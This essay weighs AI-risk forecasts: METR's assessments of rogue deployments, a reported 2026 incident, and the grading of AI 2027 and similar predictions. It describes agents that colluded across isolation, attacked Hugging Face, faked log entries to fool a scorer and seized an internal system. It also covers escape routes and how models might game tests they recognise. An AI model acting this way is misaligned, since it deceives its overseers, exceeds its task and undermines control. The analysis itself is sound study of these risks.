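The question is whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude that the most advanced models can make workable plans for copying themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need to run and replicate, and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The evidence can come from real events or from tests that closely simulate them, and the evaluator decides what counts as effective. If several evaluators disagree, a panel of experts follows the majority.

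### Where the 2023 question stands

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether a company's own AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report also drew on a separate exercise in which, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

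METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

| What models must be able to do | Evidence for a yes | What is missing |
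|---|---|---|
| Plan their own replication | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Starting agents on a company's own computers may not require copying a model anywhere |
| Acquire resources | In July 2026, OpenAI agents obtained working Hugging Face credentials and the use of a cloud computer that someone else had rented | They used these to cheat on a test, not to keep themselves running |
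| Avoid shutdown in the wild | Little, beyond the ability to start something small | METR judged that a determined company could shut a rogue deployment down |

The answer is yes only if all three abilities are present, and these findings don't show that. They also don't settle the answer for 2030. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

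In 2023, the median sceptic put the chance of a yes at 1%. With four years left and two of the three abilities partly demonstrated, that looks too low. This matters because sceptics had the most to learn from a surprise on this question. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that anyone who accepted the concerned group's odds of a yes would expect the median sceptic to learn about 120 times as much from the answer as the sceptic expected to.

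One sceptic, under the alias "James", had already given three reasons why a yes might not worry them much. The models might meet the criteria "only barely", the criteria don't require them to harm anyone or improve themselves, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. The spring assessment is a fair example of the first, since a rogue deployment that a company can shut down is a weak form of the ability. Some concerned participants also thought a yes could be partly good news, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

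### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software in a specified way and retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

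Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to get the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Most of their joint effort went into fooling this scorer, not into stealing the answers, as Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had assumed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have had a perfect score by handing in the answers they already had.

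The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in anyway, partly because they thought it would be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and several ended their own runs early by doing so. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that each agent protects itself above all.

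About 7% of the records that METR examined contained faked entries. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the scorer, not a human. They didn't disguise their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it, so the investigators could learn a lot about their motives. An agent that expected people to read its reasoning might reveal less about its motives.

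The agreed scope excluded important questions, such as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. On the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms of access. Another asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour it.

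### Two readings of the same motives

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. She fears that agents with similar motives and more patience could hide a rogue deployment inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. If the company then gave these agents more and more of its work, they could end up controlling it while governments and armies depended on its products. Cotra isn't sure there will be another warning this clear.

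Nobody can score "more than 50% of the way" because there is no agreed scale, but Cotra also gives a date. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She chose this short horizon herself, and METR already studies the question, so it is hard to see the forecast as an attempt to escape verification.

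A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. Another thought OpenAI's precautions were lacking and asked why it hadn't run the test on machines with no outside connections. Sceptics such as Barnett and colleagues could accept both points and add that people noticed the problem and can now fix it.

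The deflationary reading is right that these agents sought access and influence for the sake of a test score, but that isn't very reassuring. People worried about AI have long argued that a system with an ordinary goal will seek both because they are useful for almost anything. The sceptics' better argument is that the conditions were unusual. Impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to cheat, and shared storage let them find one another.

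The incident also bears on another of the 2023 questions. Sceptics gave a 5% chance that by 2030 developers would try to disable an expensive AI because it had sought power. The question lists hacking as an example of power-seeking, so the attack clearly meets that condition. METR reports that it could not query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, neither could OpenAI's own researchers. This doesn't show that OpenAI disabled the model because of the attack, so the question may still be open.

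### From a possible danger to a probability

A demonstration that AI can do something dangerous raises the probability of catastrophe only so far. If C is the demonstration and U is the catastrophe, then

P(U given C) ≤ P(U) / P(C),

because the chance that both happen can't be larger than the chance of the catastrophe alone. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% and the demonstration at 1%, as the median sceptic did for the METR question, can't consistently go above 10% afterwards. The median sceptic said 1%. For the concerned group the formula set no limit, since its median was 25% for both, yet its median after a yes was still 25%. Presumably most of its members already expected AI to acquire these abilities sooner or later.

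A yes answer would therefore leave the two groups 24 points apart. It would refute a sceptic who thought such abilities impossible, but sceptics had other reasons for their low estimates. They doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone or be able to, and they expected society to respond well to early harm. The break-in is evidence for the first steps of Cotra's story, in which agents coordinate and tamper with records. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which companies and governments fail to react.

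To learn how likely a catastrophe is, we would need to know how often agents misbehave, how often people catch them, and whether fixes last. Even the rate of misbehavior depends on which agents we count. Over 90% of the agents established on the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were under 4% of the total. The higher figure is the better guide if future agents can easily find one another, and the lower one is better if companies manage to keep them apart.

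### Rules that don't need a forecast

Some decisions require only evidence that something is possible. Under an if-then commitment, a developer names in advance a dangerous capability and the safeguard it will trigger. For example, a company might promise that if a model can plan its own replication, nobody will run it, even internally, without a monitoring system that has passed an outside test. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe the tests behind such commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts, because they determine who acts and how without anyone having to predict when the capability will appear.

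Tripwires avoid a problem that long horizons create for governments. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, along with any that it expects to occur less than once in 100,000 years. It would therefore leave out a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, whatever its merits, but it could include a tripwire, which needs no date. As one such tripwire, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research.

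A safeguard needs as much care as the threshold that triggers it, as the weeks before the Hugging Face attack show. On June 26, according to METR, agents found a way to gain full control of the internal system that supplied their software, which they were already using to leave one another messages. Their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given the agents control, and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which it says erased the messages. It allowed experiments to restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were leaving messages in the new copy. The warning sign had led to a pause without anyone having to agree on the chance of extinction, but OpenAI's changes didn't stop the agents from communicating.

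Mengesha and colleagues point out other weaknesses in developers' commitments: published thresholds differ considerably between developers, outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, and competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

Outside evaluators have only partly solved this. METR let companies leave its spring assessment silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and let those that stayed redact that information. It also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A company's absence from a future assessment therefore shouldn't count as a clean result.

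### When the model suspects a test

If the best models can already recognise a test, as S.K. suspects, a good result may mean very little. To see how little, suppose that a safe model always passes a test and that an unsafe one passes 20% of the time when it suspects nothing. A pass then favours the safe model by 1 / 0.2 = 5 to 1. Now suppose that the unsafe model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It passes with probability

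0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.968,

and a pass favours the safe model by only 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence at all.

This is close to the worst case. A model can consider that it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that someone was scoring them, and knowing this made them behave worse. This suggests that models may respond to a test by doing whatever they think will earn a good score, which sometimes means behaving well and sometimes means attacking the scorer.

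When a model suspects it is being tested, good results become less informative, though bad results still are informative because the model misbehaved despite having a reason to be careful. This is a problem for the METR question, because most of the agreement that Rosenberg and colleagues expected from it would come from a negative answer, which would make worried people somewhat less worried. If those people can object that the models hid their abilities, they have less reason to change their minds, and the forecast becomes harder to test than it looked in 2023. This objection is weaker for abilities than for behaviour, since a model would have to fail on purpose to hide an ability, and evaluators can look for signs of that.

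### Perplexity as a yardstick

People can game a measure too, especially once something valuable depends on it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too high for researchers to tell them apart. Test questions also leak into training data.

The temptation would be greater if a single number determined what companies may build. Suppose AI companies agreed on limits to how capable a model may become, and each had to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. In effect, this would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it would need a measure of capability. One possibility is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

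If a model gives the actual next words in a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

2^(−(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n).

Suppose a language model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These are powers of 1/2 with an average exponent of (1 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it without having to settle what counts as "effective" or "in the wild".

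But perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can make it a much better programmer or hacker without making it any better at predicting text. A company near a perplexity limit could therefore rely more on reinforcement learning and make its models more dangerous without crossing the limit.

This is a serious weakness if perplexity is the only trigger. The July agents alarmed people by cooperating, persisting and tampering with records, and a text-prediction score would have revealed none of that. Perplexity could still be useful as one signal among several. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching imperfect indicators together, and suggest private benchmarks, researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them, and the task time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete.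 A company could manipulate any one of these, but it would be much harder to manipulate them all in the same direction unnoticed.

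## AI 2027 and other forecasts graded within two years

People worried about catastrophe can also predict the steps towards it, with dates and numbers that anyone can check within months. The clearest example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027, OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The AI speeds up OpenBrain's research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story has two endings that depend on government policy, and in one, AI kills everyone.

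Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, told Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. His co-author Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021, when he wrote a year-by-year forecast whose last year is now ending. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* reviews that forecast's hits and misses.

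### The most likely year and the median

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the chances don't add up to half until then.

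When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's was still 2027 when they started drafting in January 2024, so the scenario began close to his best guess.

When the authors moved their forecasts later, several newspapers compared the new medians with 2027 and reported a delay. Lifland and colleagues rightly object that 2027 was the most likely year, not the median, but the correction is fairly small. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years rather than the three and a half suggested by the newspapers' comparison.

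### Progress divided by prediction

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded the scenario's first nine months by dividing actual AI progress by the progress they had predicted. A pace of 1 means AI is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as predicted. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion. The scenario's leading company took about two, so the valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

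Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was slower still. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5.

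They estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 numbers they graded were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They could easily have justified reporting the 84% if they had wanted to make the scenario look good.

In the scenario, AI advances rapidly from automated coding to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between about 32 months (21 / 0.65) and 51 months (33 / 0.65) after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

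### One graph, two grades

A grade depends on which version of a forecast the grader uses. The *AI 2027* website graphed the task time horizon at an 80% success rate. The authors intended each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the one before, but a bug in their code applied the reduction to each doubling of its logarithm instead. With time measured in seconds, doubling the logarithm takes the horizon from 16 seconds to 256, and then to 65,536, or about 18 hours.

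The resulting curve rose too steeply in 2025 but reached about the same place by the start of 2027. By February 2026, AI had progressed at 0.66 times the pace the curve predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared the same METR data with a typical run of their actual forecasting model, taken from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and found that AI had progressed at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

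The lower figure is the fairer grade for what the authors told the public, because the graph is what most readers saw. The higher one is a better guide to whether the model's assumptions were sound. The bug made the authors' record look worse, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to escape verification. But the episode shows that people can disagree about what even a numerical forecast predicted.

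### Forty-five months to infinity

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal complained about the graph long before the authors found the bug. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) pointed out that the curve didn't come from the forecasting model, then criticised the model itself.

The simpler of the model's two versions extends the growth of the task time horizon until AI is good enough to count as a superhuman coder. It gave a bit less than half its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

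4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years wherever it starts, even if today's AI could only do tasks that take a human a nanosecond.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that doublings get easier because AI has become more capable, so a curve that starts from a much lower level should also start with much slower doublings. It adds that an AI better than humans at software tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite task time horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

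That deals with the nanosecond, but it doesn't establish when the curve steepens or by how much, and the forecast date depends on both. Lifland guessed how much easier doublings become, without looking at what his guesses implied for the model. When he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, he estimated that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Comparing weeks with years, he estimated about 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 64 months at a steady 7% and after 15 months at a steady 30%.

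titotal made a similar point by drawing six curves, each of which arguably fits the data if you accept a plausible excuse for ignoring some of it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to about ten years away, and one never gets there. The authors agreed with this part and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. Yudkowsky suspected that adjustable assumptions had led Cotra to 2050, and the same suspicion is reasonable here, except that these assumptions led to a date only two years off.

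titotal also found a way to test the model without waiting, by running it backwards. It implied that AI tools had slowed AI research down in 2022, to about 0.6 times its normal speed, which makes no sense. The cause was another bug. The authors had meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, starting from 10% now and rising to 750% with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, research should have been running at

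1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87 times its normal speed,

but the code interpolated the total speed and got √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Fixing this delayed the median arrival date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After further corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median in this version of the model had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

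That is a big change for a forecast whose charts and simulations had persuaded many readers to take it seriously. Lifland had distrusted the model from the start and kept his own median at 2030, later than either version of the model gave. The authors had published their code and offered money to people who found mistakes, and they paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

### How the medians moved

AI 2027's authors have published their median dates for AGI often enough for readers to see whether they keep pushing the date back, unlike most of the forecasters behind the ninety-five predictions.

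| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A critic could compare Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts to those for fusion power, because over three years his expected date moved later by at least as much time as had passed. In December 2022 he expected AGI in about four and a half years, and in January 2026 he expected it in about five.

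Kokotajlo kept his forecast at 2027 for two years, as the time remaining shrank to about two and a half years, and then postponed it by more than three years during 2025. One uneventful year can't justify a change that large by itself. His other reasons included slower progress than he had expected and better models of what remained to be done. Over roughly the same period, the time remaining in Lifland's forecast fell from 28 years to nine.

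*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the median forecasts for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. (An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.) METR's newer data suggested that the task time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the task time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That second change was a judgement, and someone less impressed could have kept the requirement at three years.

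FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives the view of a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines. The company's original median for the superhuman coder was 2032, the most cautious forecast. The AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts towards that date during 2025 and away from it in 2026, while FutureSearch moved only from 2032 to 2031.

### The second grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

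The rise from 65% doesn't measure a change in speed alone, because the authors also changed what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The benchmark was one of the worst results in February, so removing it raises the average. The computing results were mostly on schedule, so removing them may lower it. Old results are of little use for estimating how fast AI is moving now, which is a good reason to drop them, but they should still count when we judge how well the authors forecast.

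The scenario's biggest miss was public concern, which it predicted would grow much faster than the authors' chosen poll showed. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong poll, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year before. One reader replied that forecasters hear mostly from people who are excited or worried about AI, and that most of the public had ignored the Hugging Face attack or dismissed it as hype. One author agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the poll over the authors' impressions. He also thought they perhaps should have left public concern out, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. They kept it in, although removing it would have raised the measured pace.

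The scenario's section on mid-2026 also did badly. It says that the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, which the authors think they would have heard about by now. It also says that OpenBrain is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The authors think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI deserves that rating, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario says, and the authors now think this is mainly because they overestimated how much it was already doing so when they wrote the scenario.

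### Ways out that remain

AI 2027's authors grade their own predictions, and the parts of the scenario without numbers give them a lot of latitude. In February they judged most of these predictions to be on schedule. One reader gave a B or B-minus to the claim that companies would update their models "frequently", because the word could mean every day or every few months. FutureSearch also found many parallels between the scenario and real events. The scenario's AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported much the same about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But FutureSearch's match between a passage about sidelining individual "AI safety sympathizers" and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is unconvincing. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of a story's details came true.

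The choice of leading indicator is a newer problem. Since August, the authors have given most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version of the method, Kokotajlo puts this speed-up at 2 times, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks a speed-up of 20 times corresponds to an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

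This implies a speed-up of 3 times by about January 2027, but nobody will be able to tell whether it has gone from 2 to 3 while estimates differ as much as they do now. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low, and Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times in a survey. The same method gives a wait of about 44 months if the true figure today is 1.04, and about 13 months if it is 4. Lifland and colleagues concede that the task time horizon is easier to measure, but they prefer the speed-up because it is clearer what level would amount to an automated coder.

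The forecasts since August are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, for example. Before that, the authors hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for such delays. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the update, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If governments slow AI down and no automated coder has arrived by then, this won't count against his forecast. The authors have themselves published proposals for slowing AI, and if governments adopt them, the forecasts will be harder to grade. The authors could largely fix this by also publishing the probability of a slowdown. For instance, someone who put it at 30%, and thought a slowdown would rule out an automated coder by 2030, would give an unconditional probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

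The grades do not cover whether AI causes a catastrophe. AI could advance exactly on the scenario's schedule and still turn out to be harmless, and because the scenario has both a good and a bad ending, either outcome would match one of them. Some of its smaller predictions concern AI behaviour. AI 2027 predicted no further incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of the previous two years, except ones that users deliberately caused, and Lifland and Kokotajlo list Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible miss.

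In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 they wouldn't be highly confident about whether the rapid change would begin in 2027. But some of their numerical forecasts for that date are easy to check, including a task time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success.

### Outside graders for *Situational Awareness*

Other people graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024 that predicted AGI by 2027. A year later, Delisle (2025) compared its numbers with public data and found that they "mostly check out". This finding depends partly on researchers' claims that new training methods save a lot of computation. One reader warned that such claims are usually wrong if nobody has yet used the method in a big training run.

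For *How did Leo do*, Harris (2026) had Claude check Aschenbrenner's main claims in March 2026. The clearest miss was on revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion, and the most generous count came to $60 billion. He also expected open-source AI to fade as companies kept their methods secret, but the best open models are now only months behind. His AGI forecast has about a year left. He called that date "strikingly plausible" but gave no probability, so the forecast would not be proven wrong if AGI failed to arrive by then.

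### Four hundred forecasters and one year

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 responses. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

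| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
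| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These worried forecasters were too low on two of the five benchmarks and too high on one, and they expected about half the revenue that the companies made, so they did not exaggerate across the board. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, as the bolder ones did, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

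Respondents were less accurate about risk ratings. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings of its models, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

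Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The 2022 tournament had a similar result, and in both cases the short-term scores didn't settle whose long-term forecasts were right. One reason may be that people who expect human-level AI later don't always expect slower progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil of Mechanize, for example, differs from Lifland largely over how informative benchmarks are about progress towards human-level AI. Lifland (2026) launched another survey in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and its questions resolve at the end of this month.

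### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026, Cotra (2026) picked five kinds of work and named two tasks for each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She scored these forecasts in August in *hurtling through 2026*, with help from two AI models.

| | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
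|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
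| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

The paper is hard to judge because AI had proved new theorems, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper alone. The AI models that helped her gave different answers about the birthday party. One model's answer was that it had probably happened somewhere without anyone reporting it.

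Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should manage about 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 of the ten tasks by the end of December. At a steady pace, it would have done three by mid-August, when 60% of the period had passed. Her scores amount to three or four, depending on the paper, so by that count progress was between on schedule and a third faster than predicted. Her estimate of 30 to 50% faster relies on her sense of how close the other tasks were and how far ahead mathematics was.

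Cotra had also given probabilities for much more extreme events by the end of 2026: 10% for AI that could do nearly all AI research without people, 5% for AI that beats the top human expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could survive without humans, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. These are among the shortest horizons anyone has given for such events, but if none of them happens by then, that will barely test such low probabilities.

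In August she didn't think the early arrivals automatically meant she should raise these numbers. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. That is a good reason for caution, but for the same reason, sceptics couldn't have used late arrivals as strong evidence against the extreme events.

How far the forecasts should move depends on how closely fast progress on the tasks is linked to the predicted outcomes. If such progress is twice as likely when AI is about to take over AI research as when it isn't, a 10% forecast should rise to 18%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the forecast should rise to about 12%. Even the stronger link would raise a 0.5% forecast of an unrecoverable loss of control only to about 1%.

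## A monthly expert panel that links catastrophe to the pace of AI progress

Cotra had to judge for herself how much fast progress on ordinary tasks should raise her estimates of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to forecast both progress and disaster. The panel has answered a new survey roughly every month since June 2025. Some questions can be checked within months and others ask about 2050 or 2100, so the institute can compare the same people's short-term and long-term forecasts.

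For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts of the kind that policymakers consult. They include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as Grace asked survey respondents to spend.

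On many questions panellists give a low, a middle and a high estimate, which lets the institute separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Each accounts for about half of the spread. Forecasts hardly differed by field, with economists and people from industry giving much the same answers. This is mild evidence that working in industry doesn't lead people to forecast earlier dates, although only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies.

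### Even odds by 2050, on one condition

The Forecasting Research Institute sets most of the deadlines, but in its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 panellists named a year themselves. The institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a strong professional (the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards) at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

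The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree on this before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Anyone who quotes 2050 without that "supposing" makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. The chance by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, in about 2057. The sum is rough because it combines two separate medians.

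The year 2050 is 24 years away, just inside the 15-to-25-year range where the ninety-five predictions cluster, so a critic could suspect these forecasters of evasion. But they joined a panel that also asks them about the end of the current year. People who fear having their forecasts checked probably don't join, so the panel's members may be less evasive than forecasters in general.

The superforecasters' median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, though that comparison involved a different definition and different people.

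### The panel as judge

A panel vote can settle a question that no measurement would, and it avoids an argument over what counts as AGI. But the answer then depends on who is still on the panel. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 would require somebody to keep the panel going for decades.

Respondents to the first survey read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

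At first Murphy and colleagues reported the average answers as probabilities, a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Critics, including titotal, pointed out that panellists had forecast the share of votes each scenario would get. A panellist who was certain that 2030 would be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid would answer 23%, while thinking there was almost no chance that "rapid" would win the vote. Another panellist who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody would vote for "rapid", and otherwise expected no votes for it, could also answer 23%.

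Even then, the second person's best answer depends on how the institute scores it. The best answer is 23% if the penalty grows with the square of the error, but 0% if the penalty grows in proportion to the error, because 0% is the more likely result.

Critics had also complained that the report left out the words "best match". People who expect AI to stall completely still have to choose the slow scenario, so its 28% includes futures with much less progress than the scenario describes.

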